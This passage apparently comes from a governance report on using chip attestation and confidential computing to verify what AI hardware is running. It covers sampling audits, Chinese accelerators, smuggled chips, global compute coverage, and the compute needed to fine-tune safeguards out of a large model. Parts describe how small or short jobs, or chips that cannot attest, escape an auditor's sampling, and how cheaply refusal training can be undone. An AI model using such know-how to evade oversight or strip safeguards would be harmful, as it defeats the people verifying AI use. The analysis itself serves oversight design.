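Protected PCIe also causes a problem for long jobs because, as of August 2025, it could not replace its encryption keys without a restart of the virtual machine. A job would crash if it used up the supply of numbers that keeps each encrypted message unique. Operators can plan for restarts, but few would add them to a training run without a good reason.

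A company that trains its own models on its own machines often has little reason to turn on confidential mode, since it has no outside administrator to keep out. The mode could make it harder for an insider to steal the weights, but the company may prefer cheaper precautions.

Cloud customers who wanted confidential mode had few places to get it. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reported that only Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud offered H100s with confidential mode in production, and that no cloud provider offered the newer B100 with it. Availability has probably improved since then. There seems to be no public count of how many GPUs run with the mode on.

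### What a missing report proves

While most honest operators leave the mode off, a missing report is very weak evidence of wrongdoing. Imagine that one operator in 1,000 is secretly removing a model's safeguards, and that all of these operators have the mode off. If 95% of honest operators also have it off, then learning that a particular operator has it off raises the probability of wrongdoing from 0.1% to about 0.105%. (These numbers are invented, but the result is similar for any very high share of honest operators.)

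Now suppose a rule requires the mode to be on and an outside auditor collects the reports. Suppose also that only 1% of honest operators fail to provide one, while everyone removing safeguards still fails to. A missing report now raises the probability that an operator is removing safeguards from 0.1% to about 9%. That is a strong reason to investigate, but more than nine in ten operators with a missing report would still be innocent. Their chip might be broken, switched off for repairs or in DevTools mode, or the network or NVIDIA's checking service might have failed.

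The rule therefore has to specify what happens after a report goes missing. For instance, an operator could have a day to explain, backed by repair records or an inspection. The rule would also need a procedure for permitting engineers to turn the mode off when they have a legitimate reason. If the auditor grants that permission freely, missing reports soon become normal again.

Blackwell can sign reports with confidential mode off, so an operator with permission to turn the mode off could still prove that the chip is genuine, runs approved firmware and remains available for checks. The auditor could then concentrate on chips that return no report. With an H100, the auditor could not tell a chip with the mode off from one that had failed or left the building, unless it had other evidence.

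### How many chips to check

An auditor might check only some of the chips each day. Suppose a company has 10,000 chips, all on the auditor's register, and 32 of them have confidential mode off for one whole day. The auditor picks chips at random, without warning, and checks each chosen chip once.

If it checks a fraction *f* of the chips, the chance of finding at least one of the 32 is approximately

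*P* = 1 − (1 − *f*)³²

The table also gives the chance if the 32 chips are off for only six hours and the auditor makes each check at a random time of day.

| Share checked daily | Chips checked | Chance if off all day | Chance if off for six hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 28% | 8% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 97% | 56% |
| 100% | 10,000 | 100% | 99.99% |

A 1% sample would probably miss a single day like this. If a longer job kept the same 32 chips off for a week, the chance of finding at least one would rise to about 90%.

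The auditor's chance of finding the work depends roughly on the total number of chip-days with confidential mode off. It has about the same chance with 32 chips off for one day as with one chip off for 32 days, if it draws a new sample every day. Spreading the work out therefore does not make it much harder to find, but a job that needs less computing power is harder to find. In this example the chips had 768 chip-hours available. A job a tenth of that size that used the chips for only a tenth of the day would usually escape even a 10% sample, with about a 28% chance of being found.

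Checking every chip may be practical. Fleet Intelligence already offers daily checks of whole fleets, and requesting a signed report takes little computation. However, the results of those checks go to the owner, and the chips checked have confidential mode off. An outside auditor would need to send its own requests, receive the reports directly and confirm that the mode was on. Sampling makes more sense for slower checks, such as in-person inspections.

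An auditor who finds a chip without a valid report must also work out why. If 0.5% of the other chips were out of service for ordinary reasons that day, a full check would find about 50 of them along with the 32. The auditor would have about 82 missing reports to explain and could not tell from the attestation system which 32 mattered.

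## Do Chinese accelerators attest, and would anyone outside China trust the result?

Huawei has described how its Ascend accelerators attest, but not which models can do it. There is less evidence that other Chinese companies' chips can attest. Even if an Ascend chip's attestation works, anyone relying on its report must ultimately trust Huawei, just as anyone relying on an H100's report must trust NVIDIA. The US and Chinese governments each distrust the other country's chip makers.

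### The chips on sale

The market researcher IDC estimates that NVIDIA shipped 678,000 data-centre accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, 44% fewer than a year earlier, and that Huawei shipped 572,000, up from a little over 300,000 (TechNode, *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%*, 2026). Alibaba's chip company, T-Head, had 7% of the market, Cambricon 5%, Baidu's Kunlunxin 4% and Hygon 3%.

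The whole market was therefore about 2 million chips in six months. The shares count chips, which differ greatly in speed, so they are only a rough guide to computing power. They also leave out chips that Chinese companies bought earlier or smuggled in.

Huawei calls its accelerators neural processing units (NPUs). Its recent models are the Ascend 910B, the 910C and the 950 series. The 910C joins two 910B processors in one package. Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025* describes a roadmap that runs to 2028, with the first 950 chip due in early 2026 and a training version late that year.

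T-Head's main accelerator is the Zhenwu 810E. According to the Chinese news site Huanqiu (2026), industry insiders rate it about equal to NVIDIA's H20, and Alibaba has installed it in several clusters of 10,000 or more chips.

### What Huawei says about Ascend

In a security white paper, Huawei (2025) describes most of the parts that attestation needs. Ascend NPUs have a built-in root of trust and check their firmware when they start. They also use DICE, a standard method for deriving a chip's keys from its secret and measurements of the software it starts, much as the H100 derives its attestation key. The NPU can then produce a report of its identity and security status. Huawei also says its start-up firmware has passed evaluation under Common Criteria, an international scheme for testing security products.

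The white paper also describes a TEE on the NPU. NVIDIA's usual confidential mode needs a TEE on the host as well, but Huawei's design treats the entire host, including its operating system and drivers, as untrusted. The NPU keeps the host out of its private memory and clears that memory before another customer's task begins. Huawei says this protects weights and data during training and fine-tuning as well as ordinary use.

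If the chips work as described, a verifier would have less equipment to trust than with an H100. It would still need evidence from the host to learn which training program had started there. Huawei offers that too, by pairing Ascend with Kunpeng, its own Arm-based server processor. Huawei's documentation for the Kunpeng 950 lists remote attestation of confidential virtual machines and a way to connect accelerators to them securely, which on paper is more than NVIDIA's Grace processor can do.

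It is hard to tell how much of this customers already have. The white paper's chapter on Ascend refers only to Ascend NPUs in general, so the 910B and 910C chips now in data centres may or may not have the NPU TEE. A notice at the front warns that a customer's purchase may not include some of the features. NVIDIA, by contrast, publishes the minimum firmware version each product needs for confidential mode.

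The clearest sign of real use is Celia, Huawei's phone assistant. Huawei says Celia's cloud models run inside the Ascend protected environment, and that a cloud machine must pass remote attestation before it receives a user's data. Huawei supplies the phone, the accelerator and the cloud, so there is little to learn from this example about whether an outsider could run the same check.

Huawei has a fallback for accelerators that lack a TEE. A component in the Kunpeng processor controls the connection so that only the confidential virtual machine can access the accelerator. This might allow partial attestation of older Ascend chips or another company's chips, but the evidence would come from the host, and the accelerator itself would not sign anything.

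Large systems are also a problem. Huawei's Atlas 950 SuperPoD links up to 8,192 NPUs, according to Techzine, but in September 2025 Huawei still listed confidential computing across a whole cluster as future work.

### A research design for the same chips

Dhar, Thorens and colleagues at Huawei's Zurich laboratory and ETH Zurich have built a more fully documented system, *GUARDAIN*, a successor to a 2024 design called Ascend-CC. They modified the firmware of an early Ascend model, the 910A, without changing its hardware.

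In this system, the owners of the model and the data send both to the NPU encrypted. The NPU cuts off the host's access to the memory the NPU is about to use before decrypting anything. It encrypts the results before restoring the host's access.

AI software breaks a job into a list of small tasks, such as copying or multiplying blocks of numbers. The NPU also verifies this list before starting, because a hostile host could add a task that copies the model out.

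A signed record of that list would interest a governance verifier because it would describe the computation on the accelerator itself. It could probably help the verifier distinguish training from ordinary use, but not determine whether that training adds or removes safeguards.

In the researchers' tests, the protection slowed the training of a 162-million-parameter language model by 0.16%, and slowed two others in use, with 125 million and 8 billion parameters, by less than 1%. Frontier models are thousands of times bigger than the one they trained, and developers spread the work over many linked chips, where encryption tends to slow it much more.

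Dhar and colleagues assume that the cloud company is the attacker and that the model's owner wants protection. This threat model, like that of NVIDIA's confidential mode, is the reverse of the governance problem. Their work shows that new firmware alone can give at least one older Ascend chip a form of attestation, but it is not evidence that Huawei has put such firmware on the chips it sells.

### Hygon, Alibaba, Baidu and Cambricon

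Hygon makes server processors and accelerators, which it calls DCUs. GMT8 Press' *HaiGuang Information releases the annual version of DCU software stack* (2026) relays a company announcement that both product lines support confidential and trusted computing. The announcement contains no details about what a DCU can sign or who could check it. The evidence of attestation is better for Hygon's server processors, which already run an attestation system in production.

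Alibaba and Baidu both design accelerators and rent out confidential GPU servers, but the servers they document use NVIDIA's technology. Alibaba Cloud describes using remote attestation to check the state of a GPU with NVLink, NVIDIA's connection between GPUs. Baidu AI Cloud's *创建异构机密计算实例*, a guide to setting up a confidential server, specifies NVIDIA's Protected PCIe mode and an Intel processor. Neither document rules out a confidential mode on Alibaba's Zhenwu or Baidu's Kunlunxin chips, but if those chips had a mature one, the companies would have an obvious reason to sell it.

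Cambricon, T-Head and Huawei helped draft an industry standard from the Cybersecurity Association of China (CSAC), *Technical Specification for Security of Artificial Intelligence Acceleration Chips in Data Centers* (2025), which took effect in May 2026. Every chip that claims to comply must have a unique identity, protected key storage, a way to close its debugging ports, and checks that reject altered or outdated firmware updates.

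The features closest to attestation are only recommendations. They include an identity certificate based on a hardware root of trust, a check of the firmware at start-up, and a TEE. Testers assess these features if the maker wants them to, but a chip can comply without any of them. Even the recommendations do not include a signed report of the firmware a chip is running. Membership of the drafting group is therefore weak evidence that Cambricon's or T-Head's chips can attest.

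Chinese standards bodies already have the concepts needed for attestation. GCC (2025), a separate industry standard, defines a hardware root of trust as a module that can measure integrity and provide trusted reports, and it draws on national standards for confidential computing. CSAC could probably add attestation to a later edition using mostly existing concepts.

The table sets the public evidence beside each maker's share of shipments in the first half of 2026.

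| Accelerator | Share | Public evidence of attestation |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend | 28% | Described for Ascend in general, without a list of models |
| T-Head Zhenwu | 7% | None established |
| Cambricon | 5% | None established |
| Kunlunxin | 4% | None established |
| Hygon DCU | 3% | A general claim of confidential and trusted computing |

Even on the generous assumption that every NVIDIA and Huawei chip in IDC's figures can attest, that leaves 38% of the market, or roughly 760,000 chips in half a year, with weak evidence or none.

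### Who holds the root of trust

Getting a chip to sign a report is an engineering problem, but whether anyone trusts the signature depends on who controls the signing keys.

Huawei could fake an attestation report by creating a new key on an ordinary computer, issuing a certificate stating that the key belonged to an Ascend chip, and using the key to sign whatever measurements it liked. A verifier abroad would see a valid chain of certificates leading back to Huawei. Huawei could also sign firmware that reported false measurements from a real chip. NVIDIA, or any other maker that controls both the certificates and the firmware, could do the same.

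Attestation works best when the chip's maker has no reason to help the party being inspected. A Chinese regulator could get useful evidence from Ascend chips at a private Chinese laboratory, because the laboratory could not forge Huawei's signature. The same evidence would be weaker if the regulator were inspecting Huawei, which trains its own AI models.

Beijing might be able to order Huawei to sign false attestation reports, and a foreign government could not rule that out by checking the signatures, however strong the cryptography. The United States has restricted trade with Huawei since 2019 on national security grounds, so it is unlikely to trust the company's certificates.

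China has the same problem in reverse.

| Who checks | Who is examined | Chip | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese regulator | Private Chinese laboratory | Ascend | Huawei might help the laboratory |
| US government | Chinese laboratory or ministry | Ascend | Beijing might order Huawei to sign false reports |
| US government | Chinese laboratory or ministry | NVIDIA H20 | The owner might refuse to attest, or use other chips |
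| Chinese government | American laboratory | NVIDIA H100 | Washington might order NVIDIA to sign false reports |

The amount of computing power that attestation covers can depend on which chipmakers the verifier trusts. If a Chinese laboratory had 6,000 Huawei Ascend chips and 4,000 NVIDIA H20s, all producing valid reports about every job, a verifier that trusted both companies could account for all 240,000 chip-hours in a day. One that trusted only NVIDIA could account for 96,000, and the Ascend chips' reports would not help it account for the other 144,000.

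### Sharing the root

A second organisation could hold part of the root of trust. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF, 2025) describes such a system, which already runs on Hygon's server processors. Its designers did not want to depend entirely on the processor's maker, and expected an outside authority, such as an industry body, to share the role.

The system uses a trusted platform module (TPM), a small, inexpensive security chip that a different company can supply. The TPM creates a key that never leaves it, and a certificate authority outside the processor company certifies that key. Each confidential virtual machine gets its own software version of a TPM, with a certificate that traces back to the physical TPM. A verifier can check two reports, one under the processor maker's root and one under the outside authority's.

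To fake both, someone would apparently need help from the processor maker and from whoever controls the TPM's keys or certificates. But the two are not fully independent, because the software TPM runs inside a protected area that the processor creates. A dishonest processor maker might be able to interfere with the TPM and feed it false measurements.

The CNCF system also covers processors rather than accelerators. For a version that covers Ascend, Huawei would have to let an outside authority certify the chips' keys, and probably let outsiders inspect the firmware. If the authority were Chinese, a foreign government would have little more reason to trust it than to trust Huawei. A jointly run authority might satisfy both sides, but they would have to agree on who runs it and how to inspect the factories where the keys are put into the chips.

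Huawei plans a "distributed root of trust" that would spread keys and measurements over several pieces of hardware, to keep a cluster secure if one piece fails or someone breaks into it. But if Huawei supplies every piece, an outsider still has to trust Huawei.

### The H20 dispute

On July 31, 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned NVIDIA over the H20. Fortune (2025) reported that the regulator was concerned that someone could track the chips and turn them off remotely, and that it demanded an explanation of "backdoor safety risks".

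The regulator offered little public evidence. According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*, it cited US lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips and unnamed American AI experts who had supposedly revealed that NVIDIA's tracking and shutdown technology was mature. It did not present a test that had found either function in an H20.

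NVIDIA denied the accusation. In August it published a longer reply, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which states that its GPUs do not and should not have kill switches or backdoors. The reply was also aimed at some policymakers in Washington who wanted to require such controls.

In attestation, an H20 signs a report about its firmware and settings. The report need not reveal where the chip is, and a failed check does not stop the chip from working. But Chinese officials could reasonably worry about the process, because NVIDIA installed the secret key in every H20 and the standard check contacts NVIDIA's revocation service. A Chinese operator that attested its chips regularly could be giving an American company a record of which ones were in use.

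NVIDIA could also revoke chips' certificates, perhaps on government orders. The chips would keep running but fail the standard check. If a rule allowed only attested chips to do certain work, revoking a chip's certificate would have much the same effect as shutting it down.

China does not object to this kind of control in its own equipment. Huawei's *Trusted Computing 3.0* describes a Chinese framework for Kunpeng servers in which a security component checks the machine's software before the main processor starts. If the component later finds an unauthorised program, it can stop the program, disable processor cores or restart the server. China's objection to the H20 is presumably about who might hold such powers. An American programme that asked Chinese data centres to attest their NVIDIA chips would face the same objection, even if it asked for nothing else.

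### Whether the chips can do the work

Ascend chips' missing or untrusted attestation reports matter because the chips can train large models. In 2025 Huawei reported training Pangu Ultra, which has 135 billion parameters, on 8,192 Ascend NPUs, and Pangu Ultra MoE, a mixture-of-experts model with 718 billion parameters, on about 6,000.

Other developers have had more trouble. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train a new model on Ascend but returned to NVIDIA for training after persistent technical problems, while still using Ascend to run models. Nearly a year later, Li (2026), in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*, drew the same distinction between training and running models for the Chinese market as a whole.

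China also has accelerators other than Ascend. Huanqiu reports that Alibaba uses T-Head's accelerators at large scale to train and run its Qwen models, but does not specify which Qwen versions Alibaba trained on them or how much of the work they did.

These difficulties mostly affect training a frontier model from scratch, which requires thousands of chips to work together for weeks. Removing the safeguards from a finished model is a much smaller job. A laboratory that preferred NVIDIA for its largest runs could still use Ascend for this, particularly if it already served the same model on Ascend and had adapted the software.

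### Whom the gap concerns

The uncertain hardware may be most of the fleet at a Chinese ministry, or at a laboratory that has followed official encouragement to buy domestic chips. A foreign verifier could not treat it as a small remainder, as it might a few old GPUs in an American data centre. The verifier would have to find other evidence about the Ascend chips or accept that it could not account for most of the laboratory's work.

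A Chinese regulator is in a better position, since it could require Huawei to supply attestation and could inspect how the company handles its keys. That would help it supervise private companies, but it would not reassure people who worry that the Chinese government itself wants a model without safeguards.

Techzine reports that Huawei is bringing the Atlas 950 SuperPoD to Europe. A government there that wanted to check what a customer's system was doing would have to decide whether to accept Huawei's signature.

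American laboratories have few Ascend chips, if any. They could send work to a foreign data centre that has them, but it would be easier to avoid a check by using their own TPUs, Trainium chips or NVIDIA GPUs with confidential mode off.

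## How much of the world's AI computing power lies outside attestation?

The AI chips sold from 2022 to 2025 have about as much computing power as 18 million NVIDIA H100s. At most 61% of that power is in chips that could attest. The figure falls to about 30% for a verifier that rejects racks built around NVIDIA's Grace processor, which cannot protect software from the machine's administrator. Actual coverage is probably far lower, because most owners seem to leave confidential mode off.

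The 18 million total comes from adding up a table of chip sales by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI.

### Counting the chips

Chip makers rarely reveal how many AI chips they sell, so Epoch AI mostly estimates the numbers from financial data. According to its *Methodology*, Epoch AI divides NVIDIA's and AMD's revenue from AI chips by estimated prices. For Google's TPUs, it uses the revenue of Broadcom, which handles their production, and an estimate of what each chip costs to make. It relies mainly on a company disclosure for Amazon and on outside analysts for Huawei.

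It then converts every chip to H100-equivalents by dividing the chip's top speed at 8-bit arithmetic, a low-precision format common in AI, by the H100's. A B200 counts as about 2.5 H100s, an A100 as a little under a third, and an H20 as 0.15. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* calls this an imperfect proxy because a chip's speed in practice can differ from its specifications.

The January 2026 edition gives these totals:

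| Chips sold, 2022 to 2025 | Chips (millions) | H100-equivalents (millions) | Share of computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Hopper (including H800 and H20) | 5.92 | 4.65 | 26% |
| NVIDIA Blackwell | 2.54 | 6.41 | 35% |
| Google TPU | 5.66 | 3.10 | 17% |
| Amazon Trainium and Inferentia | 3.50 | 1.88 | 10% |
| AMD Instinct | 0.79 | 1.02 | 6% |
| Huawei Ascend | 1.25 | 0.71 | 4% |
| NVIDIA A100 and A800 | 1.02 | 0.32 | 2% |
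| Total | 20.68 | 18.08 | 100% |

Hopper and Blackwell together make up the 61% of computing power, but only 41% of the chips by number, because the others are weaker on average. An inspector who had to find every chip that cannot attest would be looking for about 12.2 million.

The 61% excludes AMD's chips, which can attest only partly and through the host, and Huawei's, for which the evidence is mostly Huawei's own description. If a verifier accepted both, the upper limit could rise to 71%.

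In most of Epoch AI's ranges for individual chips, the high end is about twice the low end. Epoch AI is most confident about NVIDIA. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had shipped 4 million Hopper and 3 million Blackwell GPUs outside China by October 2025, compared with 4.3 million and 2.5 million in Epoch AI's model. Using Huang's numbers would raise the ceiling only to 63%.

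The January table is also missing part of the last quarter of 2025, including any AMD sales. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026) put the total sold by the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100-equivalents. The ceiling would be 65% if the additional 2 million or so were all Hopper and Blackwell, and 55% if none were. Epoch AI last updated its sales database in November 2026.

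### From 61% to actual coverage

NVIDIA sells Blackwell GPUs both in conventional servers and in racks with Grace processors. The sales table does not separate the two, but Epoch AI reports that customers mostly buy the Grace versions and that the 72-GPU rack appears to be by far the most popular form.

A verifier who needs independent evidence about software would have to leave the Grace racks out, even though NVIDIA now supports a weaker form of confidential computing on them. The result depends heavily on how many Blackwell GPUs they contain:

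| Share of Blackwell GPUs in Grace racks | H100-equivalents left (millions) | Share of all computing power |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.1 | 61% |
| 50% | 7.9 | 43% |
| 80% | 5.9 | 33% |
| 90% | 5.3 | 29% |
| All | 4.6 | 26% |

Epoch AI's description suggests that one of the lower rows applies. Even those figures may be slightly high, because they still include any Hopper GPUs that NVIDIA sold with Grace processors in the GH200.

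Older host processors could reduce the share further. NVIDIA had sold about 1.04 million H100s and H800s by the end of 2023, when the first Intel processors on its supported list had only just come out. These GPUs account for about 6% of the computing power in the table. Some have AMD hosts that are on the list, and owners can replace a host, so the reduction is probably smaller than six percentage points. But some servers sold in 2024 may also have older Intel processors.

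All of these figures describe what the hardware could do. Actual coverage is

*C* = *s* × *m* × *v*

where *s* is the share of computing power in chips that can attest, *m* is the fraction of that power running with confidential mode on, and *v* is the fraction of what remains whose reports go to an outside verifier. Nobody publishes *m* or *v* for the world's chips. If *s* were 61%, *m* 5% and *v* 10%, coverage would be about 0.3%. The last two numbers are invented, but they show how little the 61% reveals by itself.

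### What the table leaves out

Epoch AI counts chips built mainly for AI, so it excludes gaming GPUs, although it notes that some AI practitioners use them. Reliable public figures on how many high-end GeForce cards are in use are hard to find, and a count of all gaming GPUs would include many that are too weak to matter much.

The total omits gaming cards. If a high-end gaming card had the same rating as an A100, each million cards would add roughly 315,000 H100-equivalents, or 1.7% of the total. Ten million cards would make up about 15% of the enlarged total and reduce the 61% ceiling to about 52%. But gaming cards are scattered among millions of homes and offices, and few of their owners have any connection to a frontier model.

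The table also treats sales of NVIDIA's L40, a less powerful data-centre GPU launched in early 2023, as zero. This adds L40 revenue to the H100 total. One analyst forecast L40 sales of $2 billion to $3 billion for 2023, so the table may slightly overstate the number of Hopper chips.

NVIDIA's sales before 2022 are also missing, including early A100s, which first shipped in June 2020. Coverage of most other makers starts in 2024. Huawei is the only Chinese maker in the January edition, though Epoch AI has since added Cambricon. Most of these omissions make the uncovered share look smaller than it is.

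### Smuggled chips

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but smugglers have moved large numbers there. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 466,000 chips reached China this way in 2024 and 2025, with a 90% range of 211,000 to 1.09 million. Their combined computing power is about 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

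Epoch AI combined two estimates. For the first, it collected indictments and news reports about chips that had disappeared from legitimate supply chains. These cases covered about 157,000 chips. It then adjusted this count for possibly false allegations and undetected smuggling.

In one of the largest cases, the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 NVIDIA GPUs, but NVIDIA found equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 when it catalogued the company's sites, according to reporting that Epoch AI cites. It is unproven where the other 50,000 went, and Epoch AI's model allows that Megaspeed may have diverted none. Attestation reports from the 86,000 would not have revealed the gap.

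The second estimate is based on the market inside China. Epoch AI multiplied the likely number of sellers in 2024, between 38 and 150, by the number of chips each might handle in a year, between about 200 and 12,000. It then added an allowance for chips that buyers had imported without going through these sellers.

The main uncertainty in the first estimate is how much smuggling investigators have missed. Epoch AI considers detection rates from 10% to 80%. At 80%, the true total would be a quarter larger than what investigators have found, but at 10% it would be ten times as large. In an interview for *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner 2026), a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology gave the same explanation for the wide ranges.

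Two other estimates overlap with Epoch AI's. The Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, estimated about 140,000 chips for 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. An analyst at ChinaTalk, a newsletter, built on that work and estimated 378,000 for the two years together. The three estimates are not fully independent, because Epoch AI also used part of the think tank's method.

Most smuggled chips can attest. Epoch AI estimates that about 83% of the chips smuggled in 2024 were Hopper GPUs, and that those smuggled in 2025 were split roughly evenly between Hopper and Blackwell. But an owner who obtained chips illegally is unlikely to send reports about them to an American verifier. NVIDIA recorded these chips as ordinary sales, so they are already in the table, mostly in the 61%. Removing them would lower the ceiling to about 58%, or to 52% at the high end of the range of smuggling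 estimates.

By Epoch AI's count, NVIDIA legally sold China about 1.5 million H20s, but the chip's performance is so restricted that together they equal only about 224,000 H100s. The smuggled chips number less than a third as many but have about three times as much computing power in total.

### How long old chips matter

Epoch AI does not subtract retired chips from its totals. It estimates that a data-centre GPU typically lasts three to six years, but says the exact figures are controversial. It thinks many chips sold in 2023 or earlier are probably still in service.

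Rising rental prices give owners a reason to keep older chips. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that hourly GPU rental prices had risen by about 30% that year. An A100 uses more electricity than a newer chip for the same work, but it can still earn money when better chips are in short supply.

The difference between three years and six is large for the A100 and its Chinese version, the A800. This table shows how many of those sold since 2022 would still be running at the end of 2026 if every chip retired at exactly the same age:

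| Working life | A100s and A800s still running at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| 3 years | None |
| 4 years | 286,000 |
| 5 years | 1.02 million |
| 6 years | 1.02 million, plus those sold in 2021 |

Real chips retire at different ages, so the true number is probably in between. A chip's first owner may also sell it when a data centre replaces its equipment. The chip could still train models, and a verifier would have more trouble finding it.

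As a share of the world's computing power, these chips are shrinking quickly. They made up 1.8% of the total in the January table. If nobody retires them and total computing power grows by a factor of *g* each year, their share after *t* years is

*S* = 1.8% / *g*<sup>*t*</sup>

If total computing power doubles every year, the share falls to 0.9% after one year and about 0.4% after two. Recent growth has been faster. Jason Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, puts the growth in total computing power at 2.6-fold over a year. At that rate, the share would be about 0.3% after two years.

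The million A100s would still exist, with computing power equal to about 320,000 H100s, not far below the 386,000 that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI was using at the end of 2024. A regulator that reported coverage only as a percentage could show steady progress for years without anyone checking, replacing or switching off a single A100. The number of chip-hours they supply would not shrink either, staying at 24 million a day if they ran constantly.

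Chips from makers that are still expanding do not shrink as a share of the world's computing power just because the total grows. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom shipped TPUs with the computing power of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, twice as much as in the quarter before. That is almost two-thirds of all the TPU computing power in the 2022 to 2025 table. Unless Google adds confidential computing to its TPUs, new chips will soon make up much more of the uncovered total than old ones, if they don't already.

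Huawei's contribution will probably stay small. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect it to produce about a twenty-fifth as much computing power as NVIDIA. Its chips matter far more to a verifier concerned with China than to the world total.

NVIDIA's Rubin chips could increase the share of computing power that attestation covers, since a whole rack of them can attest. But they are too new to have much effect yet. Epoch AI notes that NVIDIA had recorded no revenue from Rubin by the end of its fiscal quarter ending in July 2026.

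### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI estimates that five US companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. A rule that bound only these five would cover most of this computing power but miss the other 29%, which is equivalent to more than 5 million H100s.

Google owns the most AI computing power, about a quarter of the world total. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts its holdings at around 5 million H100-equivalents, almost 4 million of them from TPUs. So roughly four-fifths of Google's computing power is in chips that cannot attest as an H100 can. NVIDIA chips supply most of the computing power at the other four companies.

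Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power, not counting smuggled chips. Adding Epoch AI's central smuggling estimate would bring that to about 9%. Epoch AI also estimates from customs records that, since 2022, about 10% of the world's AI computing power has gone to China and 72% to the United States, regardless of who owns the chips.

The owner of a chip is often not the company using it. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their computing power from cloud companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much five leading developers were using in December 2025:

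| Developer | H100-equivalents in use | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

The same attestation rule would cover very different shares of these developers' work. At the end of 2025, one Amazon campus in Indiana supplied Anthropic with Trainium2 chips equal to about 500,000 H100s, or roughly 42% of the central estimate of the company's computing power. Anthropic also rented Trainium chips and TPUs elsewhere, so the share it could not have attested was probably higher. OpenAI appears to have relied mainly on NVIDIA's GPUs, and by then mostly on Blackwell. Whether it could have attested most of its work depends largely on how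 many of those GPUs were in Grace racks.

The five developers together were using the equivalent of about 6.1 million H100s. Epoch AI estimates that the equivalent of roughly 16 million H100s was in operation at the time, with more chips sold but not yet installed. Well over half of the computing power in operation was therefore used by others, including smaller AI developers and companies that use AI to recommend videos or choose advertisements.

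## How much computing does it take to remove a model's safeguards?

With 32 of the roughly one million A100s sold since 2022, training a very large model to stop refusing requests would probably take less than a day, and perhaps only minutes. These estimates assume that a modest amount of further training is enough. If the model instead needed a huge run of reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts at tasks, the same 32 chips would take about ten years.

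Each of these figures is a possible value of *V*, the chip-hours that a forbidden job needs. Experiments since 2023 mostly support the low figures for getting a model to stop refusing requests. There is less evidence that a model retrained with so little computing could complete a long project.

### Operations and memory

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In training, the software runs each token through the model, measures how badly the model predicted it, and adjusts the weights. The number of arithmetic operations is roughly

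*F* = 6 × *P* × *D*

where *P* is the number of active parameters (the weights the model uses for each token) and *D* is the number of tokens. Each active parameter takes about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, on the way through the model. It takes about four more on the way back, when the software works out what to change.

The time in seconds is

*t* = *F* / (*n* × *s* × *e*)

for *n* chips with a top speed of *s* operations per second and an efficiency of *e*, the fraction of that speed they actually reach. An A100's top speed is 312 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic.

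The chips must also be able to hold the model. In a mixture-of-experts model, different tokens use different parameters, so all of them have to be within reach. The memory for the weights alone is

*M* = *W* × *b*

where *W* is the total number of parameters and *b* is the number of bytes that store each one.

The examples below use a model with 1 trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active. Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a Chinese open-weights model of this size. At two bytes each, the parameters take up 2,000 gigabytes (GB), which fills the memory of 25 A100s with 80 GB each. Thirty-two A100s hold 2,560 GB, which leaves 560 GB for everything else.

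That is enough only if the training leaves the original weights unchanged and adjusts a small set of extra ones. Adjusting all trillion original weights would normally take about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, or 200 A100s. Training only extra weights is common. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023), in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, used this method to retrain a 70-billion-parameter model on one GPU. The method also needs up to a third less arithmetic than the formula gives, so the times below are slightly too long.

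### Three jobs

The table assumes 30% efficiency and a rent of $2 per A100-hour. The rent is a round number for illustration.

| Job | Operations | A100-hours | Time on 32 A100s | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million tokens | 1.9 × 10<sup>18</sup> | 5.7 | 11 minutes | $11 |
| 1 billion tokens | 1.9 × 10<sup>20</sup> | 570 | 18 hours | $1,100 |
| Large reinforcement learning run | 10<sup>24</sup> | 3 million | 10.6 years | $5.9 million |

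The size of the third job is a generous assumption. The Kimi Team trained K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens, which is about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations by the formula. The third job takes a third of the computing used to train K2, the billion-token job takes about 1/15,500, and the ten-million-token job takes less than a millionth.

Someone with 10,000 A100s could finish the third job in about 12 days, and a determined organisation could afford it. Before OpenAI released its open-weights model gpt-oss, its researchers retrained the model as an attacker might. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed that the attacker could spend a seven-figure sum in dollars on GPU time. At $2 per GPU-hour, that would buy about 0.17 to 1.7 trillion trillion operations, a range that includes the third job. They did not publish what their own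 training cost.

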